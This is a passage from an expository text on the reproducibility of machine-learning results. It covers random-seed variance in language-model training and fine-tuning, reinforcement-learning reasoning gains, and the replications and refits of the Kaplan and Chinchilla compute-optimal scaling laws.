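Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied the same models in more detail. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ that two networks give to each possible next token $s$:

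$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

This is zero if the two networks make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions diverge. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and several thousand tokens of text. It hardly changed for the first 16 steps, then fell sharply until about step 256, while the networks were learning how common each word is. It rose until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and then slowly fell. The loss fell throughout, so between about steps 256 and 2,000 the networks got better at prediction while their predictions became less alike.

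Runs of the larger models became similar again faster in the last phase of training, while runs of the smallest model ended up about as different from each other as they had been before training. The networks also converged on common words and function words such as "the", but differed much more on rare words, nouns and verbs. Average loss doesn't show this difference, and the less predictable words often carry the content of a sentence. The analysis used five seeds per size. At 410 million parameters, these included the outlier seed 3, so the analysis may understate how closely normal runs of that size agree.

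A few unstable answers can create a false trend. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* reported an apparent benefit from extra training data that vanished with new seeds. Changing the seed altered the results on only 6.2 percent of the test items, but every difference between training-set sizes was smaller than that.

### Runs that fail

Van der Wal and colleagues' two outliers finished training with poor scores, but in other settings the seed can determine whether training works at all. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean training text to imitate the meaningless strings found on the web. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. In one example, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model four times on text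 with 15 percent noise, changing only the seed. Two of the four runs diverged.

They repeated each experiment with 20 seeds and reported the percentage of runs that diverged, which estimates how likely a given training setup is to diverge. The percentage rose with the amount of noise and with model size, especially the number of layers. With only 5 percent noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15 percent). No run on clean text diverged, although for any single model size, zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14 percent. The noise was deliberately harsh, drawn from just five different tokens, so these percentages don't indicate how often ordinary pretraining fails.

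Fine-tuning can go wrong in a similar way. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one of the three runs scored low, losing most of its points on the logic questions of a Greek reasoning test, where accuracy fell from around 55 percent to 36. It also failed to give its answer on the requested line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two runs. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points. The usual error bar for a test of this size, which covers only the choice of questions, is 3.4 points either way. The study puts the variation between runs at roughly twice this sampling error.

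Three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, and the study's 95 percent interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even so, this simple check overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. Other results barely changed. All three networks consistently reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. So the same fine-tuning procedure was stable for one target but not for another.

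*Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (Yuan and Zobel, 2025) used more seeds and found even larger variation in older language models. Yuan and Zobel fine-tuned BERT 100 times to classify the sentiment of financial news. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses, had a standard deviation of 0.111 across the runs. Resampling the test items for one trained network gave a standard deviation of 0.006. Researchers had used differences below 0.02 as evidence that one method was better than another. However, Yuan and Zobel used fixed settings and did little tuning, which may have made failed runs more common. They reply that it would be wrong to choose a seed after seeing the results, which is true but doesn't rule out choosing a better learning rate.

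### What this means for comparing two recipes

If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the laboratory trains $n$ independent runs per recipe, the difference between the two averages has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For example, if $\sigma$ is 1 percentage point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, because both runs vary. The difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.63 points. If A is truly one point better and the variation again follows a bell curve, B will score higher in about 24 percent of comparisons between single runs and about 6 percent of comparisons between five-run averages. If the recipes are equally good, two single runs will differ by more than 1.4 points in about a third of comparisons.

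Researchers can sometimes compare two versions more precisely by pairing runs that share a seed. If a seed tends to help or hurt both versions alike, its effect partly cancels in the difference. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compared ordinary training with training that starts on artificial bracket patterns. Ordinary training scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, and starting on the patterns added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. If the two versions had varied independently, the standard deviation of these gains should have been about 0.3 points, but it was only 0.1. Three pairs are too few to be sure that sharing seeds reduced the variation, and it may help less when the two training texts are different.

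Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap handles both designs. It resamples the seeds and the test questions separately, with replacement, and recalculates the average difference each time. The resulting range reflects chance in both the seeds and the choice of test questions. In a paired study, the method keeps runs with the same seed together.

All this still requires several training runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to measure the noise on each benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). They considered four measures of it:

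- the variation between runs with different starting weights
- the variation between runs with different data orders
- the variation between checkpoints over a whole run
- the variation between the last few checkpoints of a run

To compare the measures, they trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the last measure, which requires no extra training, correlated strongly with the other three, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for the whole run (1 is a perfect linear relationship). The last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter run can differ by 1.7 points on a hard science test, more than recipe A's one-point lead.

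Noise matters less if the recipes being compared have very different scores. Heineman and colleagues therefore combined the two into a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{(\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score})\,/\,\text{average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the last checkpoints}\,/\,\text{their average}}$$

Suppose models trained with different recipes score between 45 and 55 percent, a range of 10 points. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last checkpoints, the range is 20 times the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the range is only 5 times as large.

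They tested the ratio using models trained on 25 data recipes. For each benchmark, they checked how often the better of two recipes for small models was also better for one-billion-parameter models. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this rate well, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also made comparisons more reliable.

This gives the laboratory a good way to choose a benchmark. It only partly replaces changing the seed, because a strong correlation across benchmarks doesn't mean that checkpoints and seeds vary by the same amount. A single run also can't show whether it is an outlier. Seed 3 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia could have had steady scores at the end of training even if those scores were unusual for that training procedure.

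### Claimed gains from reinforcement learning

In early 2025, many researchers reported that reinforcement learning had made small models better at mathematics. In this training, a model writes solutions to problems with known answers, and the training makes successful solutions more likely. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested these models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

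A trained model generates text partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and changed only the seed that controls this randomness. Across 20 repetitions, scores on small tests varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. AIME 2024, a popular test, has only 30 problems, so each additional correct answer adds 3.3 points. Moving a model to different hardware could also change its score by up to 8 points.

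Many of the models were built from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill, which averaged 28.7 percent on AIME 2024 over ten repetitions. The creators of three models called Open-RS had reported large gains, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured averages of 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent and found no significant improvement. They concluded that only DeepScaleR, at 37.0 percent, had improved robustly across tests. That distinction may be too sharp, since a model called FastCuRL scored 36.3 percent and was close to DeepScaleR on most of the other tests.

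Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains in models that had not already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, so the results don't show that it fails in general. One of these models went from 51.7 to 73.5 percent on a set of 500 problems. Because each network stayed fixed, the error bars leave out variation between training runs. They can show that one DeepScaleR network is better than R1-Distill, but not that DeepScaleR's training method would work again with a new seed.

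Later studies repeated the training itself. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used three independent runs to estimate the performance a method would approach with unlimited compute, and found a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and found a standard deviation over three seeds of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that average scores varied by about 2 points between three nearly identical runs, compared with the gain of about 5 points from reinforcement learning on the main tests. Testing one of the networks twice suggested that most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the testing.

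Smaller gains can also persist across seeds, especially when both methods use the same seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, on six mathematics tests. With three shared seeds, the new method led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters, and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points at 7 billion. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of GRPO had average scores between 49.5 and 50.2 percent over six tests, and three runs of a rival method had averages between 50.4 and 51.2. Every run of the rival beat every run of GRPO, but its lead ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points depending on which two runs were compared.

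These results are more encouraging than Hochlehnert and colleagues' findings, although three seeds are few and researchers were often testing their own methods. Whether a gain appears with every seed can also depend on how it is measured. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a modified version of GRPO with the original on AIME problems, using three seeds. When the models had 256 attempts at each problem, the modified version solved more problems with every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. With one attempt, it was a point ahead with seed 42, which was used in the main experiment, but slightly behind with the other two.

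## How stable is the rule for dividing compute between model size and data?

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on relatively little text or a smaller model on more. Researchers fit rules for this choice to many training runs, so the main threat to the rules comes from decisions that all the runs in a study share, such as how to count parameters and how to fit the curve, rather than from the random seed. Different decisions have led to very different rules.

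### The formula and the best split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived their rule from the scaling law given earlier, for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{c_N}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

Since $C = 6ND$, choosing $N$ also fixes $D$ at $C/(6N)$. The loss then depends on $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + c_N N^{-\alpha} + c_D\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

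The second term falls as the model grows. The third rises, because a larger model can process fewer tokens for the same compute. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to $N$ is zero, and multiplying that condition by $N$ gives

$$\frac{\alpha\, c_N}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta\, c_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ and solving for $N$ gives the best model size:

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\alpha\, c_N}{\beta\, c_D}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

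So the best model size $N^{*}$ is proportional to $C^{a}$, where $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the best amount of data is proportional to $C^{1-a}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $a$ is one half, and model size and data should grow at the same rate. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the loss from limited data shrinks faster with more data than the loss from limited model size does with a larger model, so more of any extra compute should go into the model.

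Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had estimated $a$ at 0.73. With 100 times more compute, that exponent implies about 29 times more parameters but only 3.5 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of about 0.50 implies 10 times more of each. Between the two papers, companies built much larger models but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on roughly one token per parameter.

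To test their estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its training data, but it doesn't measure the exponent, because both models used about the same compute. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens.

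The exponent itself came from more than 400 smaller training runs, which Hoffmann and colleagues analysed in three ways:

- They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time, then found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave $a = 0.50$.
- They chose nine levels of compute, trained many sizes of model at each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to locate the best size. This gave 0.49.
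- They fitted all five constants of the formula directly to the final losses, which gave 0.46.

They also repeated the parabola analysis on another collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow about equally. In PCS terms, they perturbed both the analysis and the data, which is more than most studies do. For Gopher's compute, the first method gives a best size of 67 billion parameters and the third gives 40 billion, although the exponents look close together.

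### Why the earlier exponent was higher

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning rate, which is usually lowered gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model. Partway through a long schedule, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule ended at that point, so short training looks worse than it is. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that it accounts for little of the disagreement.

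Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to which parameters the researchers counted. Every language model has an embedding table, which turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of both model size and compute because this produced cleaner curves. In a large model the omission hardly matters, but in a small one the table can contain most of the parameters. If $M$ is the number of parameters without embeddings, Pearce and Song approximate the total as

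$$N = M + \omega M^{1/3}$$

where $\omega$ is about 47,500 for the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. By this formula, embeddings make up less than 5 percent of the total when $M$ is a billion, half when $M$ is 10 million, and 83 percent when $M$ is one million.

They substituted this expression into the Chinchilla formula and generated artificial training curves for 20 models, ranging from under a thousand parameters to about 1.5 billion, as in the study by Kaplan and colleagues. When they measured size by $M$, the best size no longer followed a power law in compute. On logarithmic axes, the slope was much steeper for small models than for large ones. A straight line fitted across the whole range had a slope of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. So even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly right, a study of small models that ignored embeddings would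 find an exponent close to 0.73.

Pearce and Song checked this by training five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used a more compute-intensive method. They reproduced the earlier study's approach with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one problem after another. The project took over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb.

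| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the parameter count lowers the count by 94 percent for the smallest model and 8 percent for the largest, so the omission distorts compute estimates most for the smallest models.

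Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small models, the best split of compute would have used fewer tokens than that. These models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, which made the best model size at low compute look smaller than it was. As a result, the best size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really did.

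The final correction was to set the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size, because small models are especially sensitive to these settings.

The two explanations start from different exponents because Kaplan and colleagues published two. Their training runs used a fixed batch of about half a million tokens and gave a raw exponent of 0.88. They knew that this batch size was inefficient for many runs, so they estimated how much compute each would have needed with much smaller batches. This adjustment lowered the exponent to 0.73, the famous figure that Pearce and Song explain. Porian and colleagues began with 0.88 because they were reproducing the training runs themselves and could correct the batch size directly. They also came close to the adjusted figure, getting 0.717 when they used their tuned settings but restored the old parameter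 count and the long warmup.

Both groups find that the omitted parameters matter most and that learning-rate decay matters little. They differ over warmup, which lowers the exponent by about 0.1 in the table but plays no part in Pearce and Song's account. This difference is probably due in part to the range of model sizes. Pearce and Song's simulation included models with fewer than a thousand parameters, where embeddings far outnumber the other parameters, so the way parameters are counted could by itself have a larger effect. The share the table assigns to each cause may also depend on the order in which the corrections were made.

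The first row of the table is a successful replication. Porian and colleagues used new code, a newer network design and different text, and got almost the original exponent. A faithful replication would therefore have supported the original rule, even though the rule changed greatly once someone included the last layer when counting compute.

### What the replication of the Chinchilla fit found

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) examined the third Chinchilla method, the direct fit, because it gave a different compute split from the other two. They didn't have the original losses, so they recovered them from a published chart. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. This gave them data on 245 training runs. They set aside five that had unusually high losses and very little training data for the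 model size, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| $c_N$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $c_D$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent $a$ | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best size for Gopher's compute | 40 billion | 72 billion |

The last row comes from putting each set of constants into the formula for $N^{*}$. The new constants imply a model almost exactly the size of Chinchilla, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The old constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, a ratio Hoffmann and colleagues did not use when they built Chinchilla.

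One cause was that the fitting software stopped before it reached the best fit. The software starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until the error stops improving. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the improvements small enough to trigger the stop early. One member of the team confirmed this after the replication appeared.

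The other cause was rounding. The paper prints $\beta$ as 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. For a typical run on 100 billion tokens, the missing 0.0049 makes the data term about 13 percent too large, because $(10^{11})^{0.0049}$ is about 1.13. Rounding caused most of the visible mismatch between the published formula and the data. But even the unrounded constants give too small a model, so the early stop also distorted the fit.

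It also made the error bars implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had refitted the formula to 100 random subsets of their data, and 80 percent of the resulting exponents fell between 0.454 and 0.455. The replication's 80 percent interval was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as large. Intervals of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so narrowing one by a factor of 50 would take 2,500 times as many, or 600,000 training runs instead of 240. The exponents agreed because the software had barely moved from its starting values on any of the subsets.

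With a realistic error bar on the exponent $a$, the rule is much less precise for very large models. The best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to $C^{1-2a}$. If $a$ is 0.53 rather than 0.50, this ratio halves over a 100,000-fold increase in compute instead of staying constant. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of $10^{26}$ operations or more. At $10^{26}$ operations, the best model could therefore have anywhere from about 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

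Even this range leaves out some of the uncertainty. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, $\beta$ rose from 0.366 to 0.452 while $\alpha$ hardly changed. Those values imply an exponent of 0.57, although the paper's table lists 0.512. Restoring five runs out of 245 therefore moved the exponent by more than twice its standard error of about 0.02. There was a reason to exclude them, since the formula fits poorly when models are trained on so little data, but another analyst could reasonably have kept them.

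### Changing the parameter counts on purpose

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, carried out something very close to a PCS stability analysis. Their stability targets were the fitted constants and the best number of tokens per parameter. Their first perturbation came from a real ambiguity in the Chinchilla paper, which lists 50 models with a parameter count for each, along with dimensions such as the number of layers. The standard formula for turning those dimensions into a count disagrees with the published figure for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. A modified formula, which assumes five blocks of attention weights per layer instead of four, matches 44 of the 50. (Attention is the part of the network that combines information from different positions in the text.)

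Nobody outside the original team could be sure which counts were right, so Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the formula with all three sets. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. With the published counts, the ratio fell by about 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute. With counts from the standard formula, it fell by 0.6, so the counts that differ most from the published ones support the paper's main conclusion slightly better.

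They then distorted the counts deliberately to see what it would take to break the result. The first distortion multiplied every count by the same number $k$, from one thousandth to one thousand. This leaves the exponent alone because the constant in front can absorb it:

$$\frac{c_N}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{c_N k^{\alpha}}{(kN)^{\alpha}}$$

If every parameter count is wrong by the same factor, every point moves sideways by the same distance on logarithmic axes, so the slope stays the same. But if every count is twice what it should be, the recommended number of tokens per counted parameter falls by roughly half at every level of compute.

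Adding the same number $h$ to every count is different. An extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest Chinchilla model but increases the largest, with about 16 billion, by only a quarter of a percent. On logarithmic axes the small models move towards the large ones while their losses stay where they were. The same drop in loss now takes place over a shorter distance, so the curve looks steeper. Its slope, ignoring the minus sign, becomes

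$$\alpha\,\frac{N+h}{N}$$

This depends on $N$, so the points no longer lie on a power law and the fitted curve can only approximate them. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied $h$ from −40 million to 40 million, the fitted $\alpha$ rose from 0.20 to 0.48, with no clear trend in $\beta$. If $\beta$ is about 0.37, the exponent $a$ falls from 0.65 to 0.43 over that range.

The subtractions resemble what Kaplan and colleagues did when they left out the embeddings, and they shift the exponent in the same direction. The match is only approximate because larger models have larger embedding tables.

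A third distortion stretched or compressed the differences between small and large models. In effect, it raised the counts to a power $s$, which divides the exponent $\alpha$ by $s$. The last distortion added random noise to each count. This mostly widened the error bars, but the fit failed when the noise was very strong.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla results withstand sizable perturbations and that practitioners can rely on them. That seems right when the error is roughly the same percentage for every model, which is why a discrepancy of 15 percent had so little effect. The result is much more sensitive to an error that affects small models more than large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also kept the losses, the formula and the fitting method the same, so their analysis can't detect problems in any of those.

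### The bias in fitted parabolas

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the parabola method of fitting. This is probably the most widely used of the three approaches because it avoids a difficult search for five constants at once. Meta used it to plan its openly available Llama 3 language models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek also used it.

To test the method, they calculated losses from the Chinchilla formula with $\alpha = 0.34$, $\beta = 0.28$ and no noise. They used five levels of compute and 15 model sizes at each, from one sixteenth to 16 times the true best size. Fitting parabolas recovered the exponent almost exactly. But the intercept, the constant in the line that relates the logarithm of the best token count to the logarithm of compute, was off by 4.1 percent. This made every predicted token count 5.1 percent too low.

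The reason is that the true curve isn't a parabola. Let $x$ be the natural logarithm of $N/N^{*}$, so that $x = 0$ at the best size, and let $p$ be the loss due to limited model size at that point. Expanding the formula around $x = 0$ at fixed compute gives

$$L \approx L^{*} + \frac{\alpha p\,(\alpha+\beta)}{2}\,x^2 + \frac{\alpha p\,(\beta^2-\alpha^2)}{6}\,x^3$$

A parabola is symmetric and has no $x^3$ term. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the true curve is also symmetric, its $x^3$ term disappears, and the parabola has its lowest point in the right place. If $\alpha$ is larger, the loss rises more steeply towards small models than towards large ones, which shifts the lowest point of the best-fitting parabola towards larger models and fewer tokens.

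The shift depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the range of model sizes, but not on compute. It therefore multiplies every estimate of the best model size by the same factor, which leaves the exponent unchanged, just as multiplying all the parameter counts by a constant does.

Sampling a narrower range makes the curve look more like a parabola. With model sizes from half to twice the best size, the error in the token count was only 0.3 percent. But researchers have to guess the best size in advance, and a wrong guess causes more error when the range is narrow. If the guess is off by the same factor at every level of compute, the exponent is still correct. If the guess gets worse as compute grows, the exponent is wrong as well. Czech and colleagues see signs of badly centred sampling in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models. In one simulation, where the guess got worse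 with compute and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were very unequal, the predicted token count was wrong by nearly 35 percent.

Czech and colleagues estimated the cost for Llama 3 using data points extracted from Meta's published chart. Their parabola fit gave the same exponent as Meta's, 0.537 for data. At $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola fit gave about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit of the formula to the same points. A run with the best split could reach the same loss as a run with that many tokens while using 6.5 percent less compute. They estimate that the wasted compute would cost $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

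Most of this waste doesn't come from the asymmetry of the curve. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal in the Llama 3 fit, and the waste was only 0.2 percent in a simulation with those values, a narrow range of sizes and a drifting guess. When Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and levels of compute where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum, the two methods almost agreed. On the Chinchilla data, the same cleaning reduced the estimated waste from 37.9 percent to 12.5 percent, which is still substantial.

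These estimates treat the direct fit as the truth, so strictly they measure how much two methods disagree. They also show that the curve is flat near its minimum, so a laboratory can choose a split far from the best one and waste little compute. A 60 percent error in the amount of data wastes only 6.5 percent of the compute.

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the formula directly, with a simplification that avoids the problem Hoffmann and colleagues had. For any given $\alpha$ and $\beta$, ordinary least squares can find the other three constants exactly, so the software searches over two numbers instead of five. Even in simulations where the parabola fits had no bias, they gave estimates of the exponent with about eight times the variance of those from the direct fit.

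A better method of fitting still leaves the exponent uncertain. This method gave 0.567 on 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs, and fitting the logarithm of the loss instead gave 0.557. Both are well above the 0.51 that Besiroglu and colleagues reported, and close to the value their constants imply when the five outliers are included. All these fits also assume that the formula is correct, and researchers have proposed several other formulas.

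### Which parts of the Chinchilla result have held up

The claim that model size and data should grow at roughly similar rates has held up well for ordinary text. Porian and colleagues reached the same conclusion with new training runs on two datasets. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.52 for model size from a parabola analysis of 323 data points. Even the higher refits of the Chinchilla data, at about 0.57, imply 14 times more parameters for 100 times more compute, much closer to 10 than to 29.

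The exponent's second decimal place is less certain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalyzed the Chinchilla data and found that nearly all its fitted values depended on which range of the data was used. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, which a single exponent can't describe. Estimates from the same dataset can also differ. On OpenWebText2, DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578, while Porian and colleagues found 0.518. Porian's team suspects that DeepSeek went through this fairly small dataset more than once, but nobody has confirmed this.

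The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable summary of the Chinchilla experiments, but there is little reason to treat it as a constant. The uncertainty at $10^{26}$ operations is tenfold, and the best split can change with the data. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), models trained from scratch on simulated particle collisions did best when size and data grew about equally. For models first pretrained on a different mixture of collisions, the best split moved strongly towards more data.

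The constants and error bars from the original direct fit did not hold up in later research, and the same is true of the explanation that learning-rate decay caused the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues. By then, other researchers had used those constants in theoretical work and in calculations of how to balance training costs against running costs.

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss with a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers who expect heavy use often train one on far more text than the rule recommends.

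## Do scaling laws depend on tuning, the fitted formula and the task?

Other researchers have checked the Chinchilla law unusually closely. Most scaling laws have had no such check, and outsiders often lack the information to attempt one. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a formula, but only 19 released analysis code and only 17 released the measured losses or the trained models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used to fit a law used fewer than 50, and most of the 51 did not meaningfully test their law.

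### Refitting the same training runs

Li and colleagues then fitted many scaling laws of their own, changing one choice at a time, and every choice they varied affected the fit. They used the recovered Chinchilla data, the training runs of Porian and colleagues, and new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The fitted constants can depend on the starting guess. Hoffmann and colleagues' procedure tries 4,500 starting points. When Li and colleagues fitted the recovered data starting only from the published Chinchilla constants, they got almost exactly those constants back, although the full search found a better fit. Starting from published constants may therefore seem to confirm them even when other constants fit the data better.

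The range of the data had a similar effect. Li and colleagues fitted one law only to models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, and another only to models trained on at least 22. At large amounts of compute, the recommended ratio was below 18 under the first law and above 22 under the second. Removing all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the recommendation a great deal.

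Training every model size with the same learning rate, as a team that doesn't tune it might, gave very different scaling laws depending on the rate. The points lay closest to the fitted curve when every model used the rate that was best for the largest models, so a close fit is not evidence that the smaller models were well tuned.

These experiments show that the results depend on the analyst's choices, but they are less useful for deciding which result is right. Li and colleagues often compare their results with Hoffmann and colleagues' published law, whose direct fit was faulty. Some of the changes are also hard to defend as appropriate perturbations in Yu and Kumbier's sense. Few careful analysts would now use one learning rate for models of very different sizes, so the full spread of results probably exaggerates how much careful analysts would disagree.

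### Formulas that fit better

The standard formula is also a choice. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares it with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which predicts a run's loss from the losses of similar runs. Neither method assumes a particular formula. The researchers dropped the five usual outliers from the Chinchilla data, fitted each method to 80 percent of the remaining runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. Both alternatives had almost half the squared error of the standard formula on the held-out runs.

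The recommended split of compute hardly changed, however. The best model size grows as $C^{0.48}$ according to the neural network and $C^{0.51}$ according to the formula. This is good evidence that the conclusion that model size and data should grow at similar rates doesn't depend on the exact formula. The test doesn't show that the neural network is a better planning tool, because the held-out runs came from the same range as the others, and laboratories mostly want to predict runs larger than any they have done.

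A better formula might do both. In the standard formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model, because the data term doesn't contain $N$. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this assumption by estimating the mixed derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial N\,\partial D$, which measures how the benefit of extra data changes with model size. The standard formula makes it exactly zero. In the measured losses it was nonzero throughout and mostly negative, which means that larger models gain more from extra data. They therefore added one exponent:

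$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{c_N}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the standard formula, and with $k$ below 1 the mixed derivative is negative. Videau and colleagues fitted both versions to two collections of training runs, one from an earlier project, Farseer, and one of their own. The table gives the average percentage error in the predicted loss.

| Runs left out of the fit | Farseer runs, standard | Farseer runs, with $k$ | New runs, standard | New runs, with $k$ |
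|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The improvement is consistent in the first three rows. The last row matters most for planning but is less certain, because the two formulas are nearly tied on the Farseer runs and the large gain on the new runs is based on only three models.

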